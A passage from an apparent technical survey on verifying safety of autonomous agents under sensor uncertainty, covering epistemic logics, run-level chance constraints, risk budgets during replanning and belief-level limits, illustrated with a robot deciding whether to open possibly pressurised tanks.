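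A learning operator L describes the observation step. L(γ) applies the program γ to every situation the agent considers possible and leaves the physical world unchanged. Learning the result of a test removes the situations that fail it. If the agent learns that one of two things happened, but not which, it still considers the outcomes of both possible.

Their example is a highly simplified plane that can only climb or descend, at 1,000 feet per second. Its true altitude is alt, and the altitude the pilot perceives is altₐ, which may differ between the situations the pilot considers possible. Each round has three steps:

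1. Observe: the pilot discards earlier perceptions of altitude and reads the altimeter. The possible values of altₐ are then those for which altₐ − alt < ε, where ε is the error bound.
2. Decide: the pilot descends if B(altₐ − T − ε > 0), where T is the longest time until the next decision. If the pilot considers it possible that altₐ − T − ε ≤ 0, the plane climbs.
3. Fly: the altitude changes at the chosen speed for less than T.

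Martins and colleagues proved that a plane that starts above the ground stays above it, however many rounds there are. Climbing is obviously safe. For descending, with altitude in thousands of feet and time in seconds, the argument is:

1. From the observation, the pilot believes that alt > altₐ − ε.
2. The condition for descending is that the pilot believes that altₐ > T + ε.
3. The pilot therefore believes that alt > T.
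4. In this logic, only perceived quantities vary between the situations an agent considers possible. The true altitude is the same in all of them, so if the pilot believes that alt > T, then alt > T.
5. The plane descends by less than T before the next decision, so it stays above the ground.

If T is one second and ε is 200 feet, the pilot has to believe that the perceived altitude is above 1,200 feet, which ensures that the true altitude is above 1,000.

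The proof depends on the assumption that the altimeter never reads too high by ε or more. This is the same safety margin used for bounded errors, now stated as a premise about belief. The direction of the inequality matters because an altimeter that reads too low only makes the pilot more cautious. An introductory example in the paper reverses the inequality, so it limits only the harmless error.

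Under the paper's definitions, the one-sided bound also means that the plane never descends. The bound allows every perceived altitude below alt + ε, however low, so after the observation step the pilot always considers a dangerously low altitude possible. The theorem therefore holds without the descending case ever arising. A two-sided bound, which Martins and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper to describe noisy sensors, avoids this problem. The safety argument still works, and the pilot can descend whenever the true altitude is above T + 2ε, or 1,400 feet with the figures above.

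This proof does not strictly need the belief operator. Martins and colleagues note that an engineer can make altₐ an ordinary variable, let it take any value the noise allows, and have the controller test it directly. This works because safety has to hold in every execution. It fails for a claim that some execution reaches a goal, because a single lucky reading would make the claim true. The translation also flips the sign of ε, which an engineer could easily get wrong. "The pilot considers it possible that altₐ − T − ε > A" becomes altₐ − T + ε > A.

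The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, motivated this research. According to CPS-VO's *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of the project, the only mechanical problem was a temporary fault in the speed sensors, and neutral inputs would have kept the plane safe. One pilot appears to have believed that the plane was flying too fast, and the other that it was stalling. Each took actions that would have been safe if he had been right, but their actions cancelled out and the plane stayed in a stall until it crashed. The altitude proof does not cover a case like this, because a faulty sensor can violate the error bound and the model has only one pilot. The logic allows for several agents, but they can have beliefs only about the physical world, not about each other's beliefs.

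### Degrees of belief

Outright belief treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, replaced it with degrees of belief. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In their version, each situation s′ that the agent considers possible in situation s has a weight p(s′, s). When an action or sensor reading occurs, the weight of each possible situation is multiplied by the likelihood of that action or reading there. The degree of belief in φ is

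Bel(φ, s) = [ sum of p(s′, s) over the situations s′ where φ is true ] / [ sum of p(s′, s) over all s′ ].

For the tank, this gives the same figures as Bayes' rule.

The advantage of the logic is that the designer need not choose a single starting distribution. In Belle and Levesque's example, a robot's distance from a wall is uniformly distributed over either {2, 3} or {1, …, 10}, and the robot does not know which. Similarly, an engineer could specify that either 10 or 20 percent of tanks are under pressure. After a "clear" reading, the degree of belief in pressure is about 0.6 percent in the first case and 1.4 percent in the second. The engineer can therefore conclude that the degree of belief is below 1.5 percent without knowing whether 10 or 20 percent is right.

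The original theory adds up the weights of separate situations, so it cannot handle a distance that may be any real number. Belle and Levesque replace the sum with an integral over the possible values of the measured quantities. Suppose the robot's distance from the wall is uniformly distributed between 2 and 12 units, and the robot then moves 4 units towards the wall, stopping if it makes contact. The robot is touching the wall with probability 0.2, because a fifth of the possible starting distances were at most 4, and the remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over distances up to 8. This mixture of a single point and a continuous range follows from the description of the move, so the engineer does not have to work it out separately.

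With continuous quantities, a degree of belief of 1 is not the same as knowledge. Before the robot moves, its degree of belief that the distance is not exactly 5 is 1, because any single value has probability zero. But the distance could still be exactly 5.

A sensor's error can also depend on facts other than the quantity it measures. Belle and Levesque describe a sonar whose error has a variance of 1 in normal temperatures and 16 below freezing, so a reading changes the robot's beliefs about the temperature as well as the distance. If the error depends only on the measured quantity, and measuring does not change the world, their theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

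### Which observations matter

A designer also has to decide what the agent should observe. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) defines a combination of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the system do worse. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down if people want to cross, whatever the colour of their shirts. The number of people matters only if the car is also meant to save time, because a large group might make a detour worthwhile.

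Rakow keeps a model of the real world separate from the worlds the system believes possible. The system chooses the action that looks best in the believed worlds, but the model of the real world determines what happens. The designer can treat the mission as a game between the system and its environment, and check whether the system still achieves its goals when some observation or piece of knowledge is missing.

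The believed worlds need not include the real one, and a false belief counts against the system only if it affects the goals. For example, mistaking a giant flower pot for a litter bin may be harmless. Rakow's "knowledge" can also be false, because the system cannot check it against the real world.

Under this definition, a robot that must be certain never to open a pressurised tank has to leave every valve shut, with or without the gauge. The gauge matters only if the designer accepts some risk or the gauge's dangerous error rate is zero.

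### Duties to find out

The stop rule lets a robot avoid restrictions by remaining ignorant. A logic with K can close this gap by requiring the agent to find out. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, write such a requirement for faults that the agent cannot observe directly:

G(fault → within D steps, K(a fault has occurred)).

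They prove that a system satisfies this formula exactly when an engineer could build a monitor that never gives a false alarm and always raises the alarm within D steps of a fault. Engineers can therefore use the formula to check, before building the monitor, whether the sensors provide enough information.

Their examples show how this can fail. Suppose a light is on whenever a machine is running normally. If a fault leaves the light on, the agent never finds out. If a fault turns the light off for one step, the agent knows immediately and still knows after the light comes back on. In a third machine, every fault eventually turns on a red light, but this can take arbitrarily long. The agent always finds out in the end, but no value of D satisfies the formula.

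They also define the reverse duty, to certify that nothing has gone wrong. For example, as long as a device is working properly, a monitor might have to know that the device had no fault up to ten samples ago. This is closer to what the go rule needs, since "no fault detected" does not mean there was no fault.

An agent could never satisfy a duty to know whether there is pressure in the tank, because no number of gauge readings gives knowledge either way. A designer with such a sensor has to require a sufficiently high degree of belief instead.

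Nested operators can also describe what one agent knows about another. In an example from Bollig, one agent receives a signal if and only if a hidden fact is true. A second agent does not receive the signal but knows how the system works, so it knows that the first agent knows whether the fact is true, without knowing the answer itself. A supervisor in that position could safely leave a decision to a robot. Rakow leaves out beliefs about beliefs, on the grounds that safety-critical systems usually rely on conservative approximations. The Air France accident is a reason to include them when two agents share the controls.

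### The cost of checking

A model checker is a program that decides whether every run of a finite model satisfies a formula. How much computation this takes depends on which operators the formula contains. For formulas about time alone, the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Bollig and colleagues compare this with several logics of knowledge, for agents that remember all their observations:

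- If the formula refers only to the present and future, and does not nest one agent's knowledge inside another's, polynomial memory is still enough. The stop rule and the go rule are both of this kind.
- If it can also refer to the past, as in "a fault has occurred", the memory required can grow exponentially, even with one agent and a single K. Two histories may look the same to the agent and end in the same state, but differ in whether there was a fault, so the checker has to keep track of more than the possible states.
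- If it can nest different agents' knowledge without limit, no fixed number of repeated exponentials is enough to bound the cost.

Adding probabilities can make the problem impossible to solve in general. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, consider an agent that remembers all its observations of a finite random system. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether the agent's probability for a given fact could ever exceed a set threshold. The difficulty arises because "ever" sets no time limit, and a program can check a formula that covers only a fixed number of steps.

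## Bounding the probability of harm over a whole run

A robot that relies on the tank's gauge can never be certain that a tank is harmless, so a designer who wants it to open any valves has to accept some risk. A run-level limit fixes the amount. Before the run starts, the probability that the true state becomes unsafe at any point during it must be at most a set number. For a vehicle, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, write this as

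P(x₀ ∈ C or x₁ ∈ C or … or x_T ∈ C) ≤ α,

where xᵢ is the true state at step i, C is the set of collision states, T is the last step and α is the limit. Engineers call this a joint chance constraint, because one limit covers all the steps jointly.

A run counts as harmful if the true state enters C, whether or not the agent notices, so the agent's belief does not appear in the formula. The probability is an average over everything that could happen in the run, including every observation the agent might receive. Observations affect the risk only by changing what the agent does. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that if the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions, the observations cancel out of the calculation.

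### One limit for the run or one for each step

A limit on the probability of failure at each step is much weaker than the same limit on the whole run. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Without independence, it could be anything from 1 percent, if a hidden fault makes all the steps fail together, to 100 percent, if no two failures ever occur in the same run. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 independent steps within 1 percent, the designer has to limit each step's chance to about 0.01 percent.

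Separate limits are still common. *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), which covers replanning a rocket's path after a fault, gives each constraint its own maximum probability of violation. These limits bound the risk to the whole flight only if they are added up.

A run-level limit also means little until the designer specifies how long a run is. A robot that opens the valve after every "clear" reading has a 0.5 percent chance of opening at least one pressurised tank if a run covers one tank, 9.5 percent if it covers a shift of 20 tanks, and 63 percent if it covers 200.

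A fixed limit gets harder to meet as the run gets longer, because the risk accumulates. Zhitnikov and Indelman count this as a drawback, but a designer who relaxes the limit to compensate accepts a higher probability of harm in each run. Huang and colleagues make that choice explicit by letting the limit grow with time, as ρ₀ + δT. Setting δ to zero gives a fixed limit for a single task, and setting ρ₀ to zero gives a rate, such as one chance in a thousand per million steps.

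### What averaging permits

Take one tank as the run and 1 percent as the limit. Opening on "clear" uses only half of the allowance. The robot can use the other half on alarms. Pressurised tanks with an alarm make up 9.5 percent of all tanks, so the robot can open on a fraction 0.005 / 0.095 of alarms, which is 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. It might choose them with a random number generator. For every 1,000 tanks, the expected results are:

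| Policy | Pressurised tanks opened | Harmless tanks opened | Within the 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every valve shut | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Open on "clear" | 5 | 810 | yes |
| Open on "clear" and on 1 alarm in 19 | 10 | 815 | yes |
| Open every valve | 100 | 900 | no |

Each time the robot opens a valve after an alarm, the probability of pressure under its belief is 51 percent. The run-level limit allows this because alarms are fairly rare and the robot seldom acts on them.

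*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover with the same problem. It can drive through tunnel A, which has a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Driving over rocks does 10 units of wheel damage, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. Since the damage is either 10 or nothing, the chance of damage can be at most 50 percent. The rover has a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage from driving through it rises to 8, but the optimal policy still sends the rover in. The policy meets the limit because the expected damage is calculated at the start, where it averages 5 over the good and bad readings. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

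Averaging can also hide a single very bad case. In an example from Zhitnikov and Indelman, an agent must stay safe with probability at least 0.7 and may receive any of three equally likely observations. After two of them it is certain to be safe, and after the third its probability of staying safe is only 0.1. The average is exactly 0.7, so the plan passes.

### Whether this counts as safe

The case for accepting these policies is that they deliver what the operator asked for. An operator of 1,000 robots who sets a limit of 1 percent per run can expect at most ten accidents per 1,000 runs, however the robots distribute the risk. Averaging also lets a robot take more risk when the benefit is greatest. A rescue robot could stay out of burning buildings on most days and enter one, at high risk to itself, when someone is trapped inside. A rule that limited the risk after every observation would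 forbid it from entering.

The case against bounding risk only over the whole run is strongest when the risk falls on someone else. A worker beside a tank whose alarm is sounding faces a 51 percent chance of an accident if the robot opens the valve, and gains nothing from the robot's caution at other tanks. Opening valves after alarms is also a poor trade overall, because it adds five accidents and fewer than five useful openings per 1,000 tanks. An operator who knew this would probably not want the robot to use the rest of its allowance.

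Whether the robot uses all the risk the limit allows depends on the reward. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* how an ordinary objective can make failure attractive. In their smallest example, one action has no cost and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25 percent, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action half the time, although always choosing the second would succeed twice as often. Their agents observe the true state, so sensor error does not explain the result.

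Schmid and colleagues propose minimising only the cost of safe runs, because saving fuel doesn't matter if the airliner crashes. They accept the ordinary trade-off where violations are reversible, such as an office reaching 26 °C instead of 23 °C. Their change removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it would not stop the robot from opening tanks after an alarm, because the robot does that for the sake of the harmless ones.

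A penalty for accidents would stop it. If opening a harmless tank earns 1, any penalty between about 1 and 162 for opening a pressurised one makes it best to open only after "clear". Above 162, the best policy is to leave every valve shut. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* gives this kind of sensitivity as a reason to use limits, because a policy can be far too risky or far too cautious depending on the negative reward designers choose to represent a constraint. With a limit, designers also don't have to decide how much reward would offset an accident.

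Under a run-level limit on the probability of harm, a small leak counts as much as an explosion. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) accounts for severity by judging each action by its average cost over the worst fraction of the states in the belief.

### Planning within a limit

A POMDP with a run-level limit is a chance-constrained POMDP. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit. To do this, it needs to know how much risk each part of a plan contributes. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, call this execution risk, the probability that an agent following the plan will violate the constraint from a given point in the run onwards.

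The planner computes execution risk backwards from the end of the run. Let r(b) be the probability that belief b gives to the unsafe states. For a plan that takes action a next, the execution risk is

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ P(o | b_safe, a) × er(bₒ).

Here b_safe is the belief with the unsafe states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and bₒ is b_safe updated after action a and observation o. Either the state is already unsafe, or it is safe and may become unsafe later. Removing the unsafe states prevents the planner from counting the same failed run twice. *Vulcan* (2018), a planner for agents that observe the true state, does not need this step because such an agent always knows whether it has failed. *Vulcan* also lets the permitted risk rise with the expected reward.

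For the policy that opens on "clear" and, at random, on 1 alarm in 19, the execution risk is 1 percent before the robot reads the gauge. The risk falls to 0.6 percent after "clear" and rises to 2.7 percent after an alarm. If the random draw after an alarm comes up "open", the risk rises to 51 percent. The run-level limit applies only to the 1 percent risk before the reading.

Santana and colleagues' algorithm builds a tree of possible actions and observations, starting from the initial belief. For branches it has not yet explored, it uses an estimate of execution risk that never exceeds the true risk. If even this estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm discards the branch. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the same search for a self-driving car, with a belief about the car's state at each node of the tree.

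In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) identify two weaknesses in the algorithm. If the search stops early, the algorithm may still be using its optimistic estimates. In their example, the interrupted algorithm selects a plan with an estimated risk of one quarter, but the actual risk is three quarters, above the limit of two thirds. The algorithm also considers only deterministic policies, which can have arbitrarily lower expected reward than randomised ones.

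At the tank, the second weakness can look like an advantage, depending on the numbers. With a 1 percent limit, a deterministic robot opens on "clear" and never on an alarm, because opening on every alarm would break the limit. But if the limit were 10 percent, it could open every tank without looking at the gauge. The rover's policy in the cave is deterministic too.

*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) allows randomness and also handles requirements about the order of events, such as "always return to a charging station when the battery is low". The method adds a small automaton to the state to record how much of the requirement the run has fulfilled. It then solves a series of ordinary POMDPs, adjusting the reward for satisfying the requirement after each one, and combines the resulting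 policies into a mixture. The agent picks one policy from the mixture at random before the run and follows it throughout. For the tank, the mixture could be "open on clear" in 18 runs out of 19 and "open regardless" in the other. This has the same expected results as opening on 1 alarm in 19, but in some runs the robot would ignore its gauge from the start.

Their theorems guarantee the limit only to within an error that the designer can bound in advance and reduce with more computation. Someone who needs the probability of violation to stay within 1 percent should therefore give the algorithm a lower limit.

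### Dividing the allowance

Many planners avoid computing the joint probability by splitting the limit into smaller ones. They rely on Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace a joint limit with individual limits that add up to no more than the joint one. The inequality holds whether or not failures are independent. The bound is nearly exact when failures are rare and independent, but overcautious when several failures tend to occur in the same run.

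Suppose the robot has a shift of 20 tanks and a limit of 1 percent on the probability of harm over the shift. Splitting this evenly allows 0.05 percent per tank. Opening a tank after one "clear" reading uses 0.5 percent, so under the even split the robot could not open any tank on a single reading. If it reads the gauge twice, with independent errors, and opens only after two "clear" readings, it uses 0.025 percent per tank. It can do this for all 20 tanks and will open between 14 and 15 harmless ones on average. It could instead use the whole 1 percent on two tanks, with one reading each, and leave the other 18 shut. This plan also respects the limit, but it opens fewer than two harmless tanks on average.

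An even split is simple to compute but often wasteful, as *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) acknowledges of its own method. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed total risk allowance in a simple four-step control problem. When the planner allowed more risk in the later steps, the controller acted more forcefully and violated the true limit with an average probability of 1.74 percent. When the planner allowed more risk in the earlier steps, the average probability was 0.25 percent, about one-seventh as high for the same total allowance.

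Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, divide the allowance among obstacles whose exact positions the robot does not know. Around each obstacle they draw a "shadow", a region that contains the real obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. An equal division would give a distant obstacle the same share of the allowance as one beside the path. Their algorithm instead enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the path, which gives the smallest ε for that obstacle, and adds up these values. Distant obstacles then use almost none of the allowance. In one of their examples, this method certified a path as safe when an equal division could not.

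### How replanning renews the allowance

Most robots carry out only part of a plan before they take new readings and plan again. If each new plan is allowed the full original limit on the probability of harm, the total over the run can exceed that limit. With 20 successive plans, each with a 1 percent chance of harm before the next one replaces it, the total probability of harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

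In an example from Axelrod and colleagues, a robot chooses a path with a 0.3 probability of collision, most of it at the first obstacle. Once the robot has passed that obstacle, the rest of the path is nearly free of risk, but it switches to a shorter path with a collision probability just under 0.3. Its current plan always meets the 0.3 limit, yet a robot that behaves this way collides with probability 0.51, because it doesn't count the risk it has already taken.

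Dividing the risk allowance over time does not by itself keep the total within the limit. Huang and colleagues consider a planner that looks N steps ahead, executes the first step and plans again. To keep the total risk within α over T steps, a designer might allow each plan a risk of αN/T. With a limit of 1 percent, 100 steps and plans of 10 steps, each plan is allowed 0.1 percent, an average of 0.01 percent per step. But a plan may put its whole 0.1 percent on the first step and none on the later ones. The planner then executes that first step and replans, and the next plan can do the same. In the worst case, every executed step carries a risk of 0.1 percent and the total is 10 percent, ten times the limit.

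Replanning can also make an agent more cautious than its original plan. Ho and colleagues' rover chose tunnel A because the risk, averaged over both possible readings, met the limit. If the rover replans after a bad reading, the limit applies to its new belief, and it turns back to tunnel B. In a simplified version with numerical rewards, turning back earns the rover less on average than choosing tunnel B from the start.

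### Charging risk as it is about to be incurred

Axelrod and colleagues' remedy is to keep an account. Just before the robot takes a risk, it calculates the probability of harm from its current information and adds that to a running total. At every moment, the policy must satisfy

risk already charged + expected risk of the rest of the plan ≤ ε.

Under this rule, a risk still counts against the limit after the robot survives it. The robot in their example would have used most of its 0.3 at the first obstacle, so it could not switch to the shorter path. The rule also limits averaging over random choices. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin and takes a path with a risk of 1.5ε on heads and 0.5ε on tails. The average risk is ε, which meets a run-level limit, but the rule forbids the riskier path because the accumulated risk on heads would exceed ε.

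With 20 tanks and a limit of 1 percent, the robot can never open after a single alarm, because that would add 51 percent to its total risk. Opening after one "clear" reading adds 0.6 percent, which leaves too little for a second such opening. Opening after two "clear" readings adds about 0.034 percent, so the robot could do that 29 times before it had to stop. Operators may find it strange that the robot must stop even if nothing has gone wrong, but if it reset the total to zero, its risk over the whole run would no longer have a fixed limit.

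Axelrod and colleagues call this condition absolute safety. They prove that it implies policy safety, under which the total probability of collision stays within ε whatever the robot observes. Policy safety lets the robot put off choosing a complete safe path if it is certain to get important information later, whereas absolute safety requires it to have a safe path already, in case the information never comes. Axelrod and colleagues have an efficient way to check absolute safety but not policy safety.

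Ho and colleagues build a similar rule into the planning problem. After every possible history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. They prove that if any policy meets this condition, one of the best such policies is deterministic, so the agent has no reason to choose actions at random. Under this rule, the rover avoids tunnel A after a bad reading. Such rules are close to a belief limit because they depend on what the agent believes when it acts, as well as on the average over runs.

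Huang and colleagues applied a risk budget to a real autonomous heavy truck. The budget starts at ρ₀ and grows by δ at each step. Before each action, the planner subtracts the risk of a collision at the next step and the risk of an emergency stop after that. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the truck stops. They prove that the total risk over T steps stays within ρ₀ + δT, provided that some plan fits the budget at the start. The proof also relies on the models that predict how other vehicles move, and it counts a stationary truck as safe even if another vehicle hits it.

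It is easy to miscount the risk of a whole run when the agent replans. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans flights for a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle, and limits the probability that the drone runs out of energy during the mission. When the drone replans, the formula reserves part of the limit for later flights but does not appear to subtract the risk of flights already made. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the first plan has two flights with a risk of 0.5 percent each. After the first flight, the formula would allow the second the full 1 percent, for a total of about 1.5 percent. The limit would then hold for the rest of the mission, given that the drone has not yet run out of energy, but not for the mission as a whole.

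### What can be computed

Checking a policy is much easier than finding one. Ahmadi and colleagues note that for a fixed policy with finite memory and a finite number of states, calculating the run-level risk reduces to solving a system of linear equations. A designer can therefore find a candidate policy by any method, including trial and error, and then compute its risk from the model.

Finding the best policy is hard even when the run has a fixed length. Huang and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. Even with two actions, two possible observations and five decisions, an agent has 31 situations in which to choose, and therefore 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic policies.

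If the run has no fixed length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given set of states with a probability above a given number. This is the standard threshold problem. If the states are unsafe, solving the problem would show whether any behaviour by the agent could break the limit. If they are goal states, and harm prevents the agent from reaching them, it would show whether the agent can finish its task safely often enough. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this kind of planning undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing.

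*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves a version in which the threshold is fixed and the agent always receives the same observation, so it learns nothing from observing. The proof converts any program for a simple computer, whose only memory is two counters, into a POMDP. If the program halts, some sequence of actions reaches the target with probability above the threshold, and if it runs forever, no policy does. An algorithm for the threshold problem could therefore determine whether any given program of this kind halts, which is impossible.

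According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), whether an agent can keep the probability of harm within a given limit remains undecidable when the agent is restricted to a finite memory, if the designer sets no bound on its size. The exception is a limit of exactly zero, for which the method of belief supports gives an answer.

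Recent planners work around these results by approximating, and their guarantees differ. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) turns staying safe into an ordinary reward problem in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 if it ever enters an unsafe state. As the discount on future rewards becomes negligible, the policy that maximizes reward becomes the one most likely to stay safe. This method assumes that the agent's observations reveal when it has entered an unsafe state.

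*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a spacecraft to inspect a satellite without entering a forbidden zone around it. At every setting tested in simulation, the violation rate was at or below the requested limit. This result was measured rather than proven, and it applies only to the simulated conditions.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) aims to guarantee a limit on the probability of failure for a robot whose exact dynamics the designer does not know. That probability is an average over planning problems as well as over what happens in each one. The robot could therefore fail every time in one kind of building and still meet a 5 percent failure limit, as long as no more than 5 percent of its tasks were in such buildings and it never failed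 elsewhere.

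## Limiting what the agent may believe when it acts

A limit on the risk of a whole run does little for a worker who is standing beside a tank while its alarm sounds. A belief limit applies at that moment. It allows the agent to take an action only if

b(U) ≤ τ,

where b(U) is the total probability that the agent's current belief gives to the unsafe states, and τ is the limit. If τ is 1 percent, the robot may open the valve after a "clear" reading, when its belief gives pressure a probability of 0.6 percent. It may not open after an alarm, when the figure is 51 percent, however careful it has been at other tanks. With a limit of zero, the robot may act only if it knows that there is no pressure, as Moses's principle requires.

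Checking every belief avoids the averaging over observations that *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) considers unsuitable for safety.

A belief limit is also easy to audit. An inspector with the robot's log of readings and actions can recompute the belief at each opening and check whether the robot complied, without knowing which tanks were under pressure. The inspector can't tell from the log whether the figures of 10, 5 and 90 percent used in the calculation are right. A belief limit also doesn't restrict how often the robot acts, so the risk still builds up over a long run.

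### Temporal logics over beliefs

Many rules about beliefs involve an order of events, such as "keep reading the gauge until you are sure, then decide". Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report*, introduced distribution temporal logic to express them. Its formulas combine state predicates, which hold when the true state belongs to a certain set, with belief predicates, which hold when some function of the belief is below zero, as in b(pressure) − 0.01 < 0. Operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually" join these predicates. Jones and colleagues work out the part of the logic whose formulas a finite run can satisfy, so a designer would write "until the end of the shift" instead of "always".

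The function of the belief can be its entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two states are equally likely. For the tank, it is 0.47 bits before the reading, 0.05 bits after "clear" and almost exactly 1 bit after an alarm, so a reading can leave the robot more uncertain than before. A demand for low entropy is not enough as a safety requirement, because a robot that is 99.4 percent sure the tank is pressurized has the same entropy as one that is 99.4 percent sure it is not. The demand requires the robot to find out which is true, but the designer still needs a belief limit to govern what the robot does with the answer.

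Jones and colleagues illustrate this with three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time. An agent repeatedly flips one of them without knowing which it is, and must name the most likely coin once the entropy of its belief falls below a set level of 0.8 bits. If the coins are equally likely at the start, the entropy is 1.58 bits. Three tails in a row reduce it to 0.94 and a fourth to 0.72, when the agent is 83 percent sure that it has the 25 percent coin. An older logic for systems with hidden states could not express this rule because it could compare probabilities only with fixed numbers, not state an entropy limit or pick out the most likely coin.

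Their larger example is a robot that searches two rooms after a disaster. If it is more than 90 percent sure that a survivor is in a room, and puts the probability that the room is unsafe above 25 percent, it must carry the survivor to the other room. It continues until its entropy about each room's safety and occupants is below 0.375 bits and any survivors are actually in a safe room. The last condition is a state predicate, so a monitor can calculate only the probability that the robot has met it. In 250 simulated runs, a robot that changed rooms on a fixed schedule got all survivors to safety 86 percent of the time. A robot that changed rooms when its entropy was low enough succeeded 91.6 percent of the time, although its calculated probability of having fulfilled the formula averaged 99.2 percent.

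Robotics researchers have since developed several logics of this kind. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes one for normally distributed beliefs. It also describes planners that use beliefs to guide exploration rovers and flying robots whose position is uncertain. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) uses a logic for finite sequences of beliefs. Its basic statements set a minimum probability that the robot is in a given region, so a designer can write "eventually be at least 95 percent sure of being in area A, and after that in area C".

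When the belief is a normal distribution, a belief limit becomes a safety margin. Suppose a vehicle's belief must assign at least 95 percent probability to its not having passed a 2-metre line. If the standard deviation of its position estimate is σ metres, the estimate must stay below 2 − 1.645σ. With a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the vehicle has to stop at an estimated 1.67 metres, and with 5 centimetres it can go on to 1.92. Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, build their planner on conditions of this form. The planner can also limit the total variance directly.

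Because better information shrinks the margin, a robot may go out of its way to get it. In simulations by Han and colleagues, robots made detours to places where their sensors were accurate, although nothing in the objective rewarded exploration. In work by Ho and colleagues, an underwater robot moved close to the surface, where it could measure its position well, before it entered a cave. Their delivery drone could get a satellite fix only above the rooftops but was not allowed to fly that high with a package, so it climbed first and then collected the package.

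### Where "not" goes wrong

A robot that is 94 percent sure it is inside an obstacle satisfies the condition "not at least 95 percent sure that it is inside". To avoid the obstacle, it should be at least 95 percent sure that it is outside, which means it assigns a probability of at most 5 percent to being inside. When that probability is between 5 and 95 percent, the robot is not 95 percent sure of either.

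The rule for the tank could be "never open when you are at least 99 percent sure that there is pressure" or "open only when you are at least 99 percent sure that there is none". The first adds a threshold to the stop rule. If the gauge's errors are independent, the probability of pressure is 51 percent after one alarm, 91 percent after two and 98.96 percent after three. The first rule would therefore let the robot open the valve after three alarms in a row and forbid it only after a fourth.

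The remedy is to negate the statement about the world before attaching the probability. Ho and colleagues add a separate basic statement for being outside a region with high probability. Han and colleagues leave negation out of their formulas. A designer who needs the opposite of "the position is at least D" first reverses the inequality, then requires the result to hold with high probability.

Ho and colleagues run into this problem in their own examples, just after explaining it. They let o stand for being outside the obstacles with high probability, and then require "always not o". They evidently mean "always o", because "always not o" literally requires that the robot never be confident that it is clear of the obstacles.

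The words "and", "or" and "always" need the same care. A robot that is 95 percent sure of missing each of two obstacles may be only 90 percent sure of missing both. If it is 95 percent sure that a survivor is in one of two rooms, it may still be far from sure which one. Requiring the robot to be 99 percent sure at every step that it is safe is also different from requiring it to be 99 percent sure that it will stay safe for the whole run.

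### Planning for beliefs the agent does not have yet

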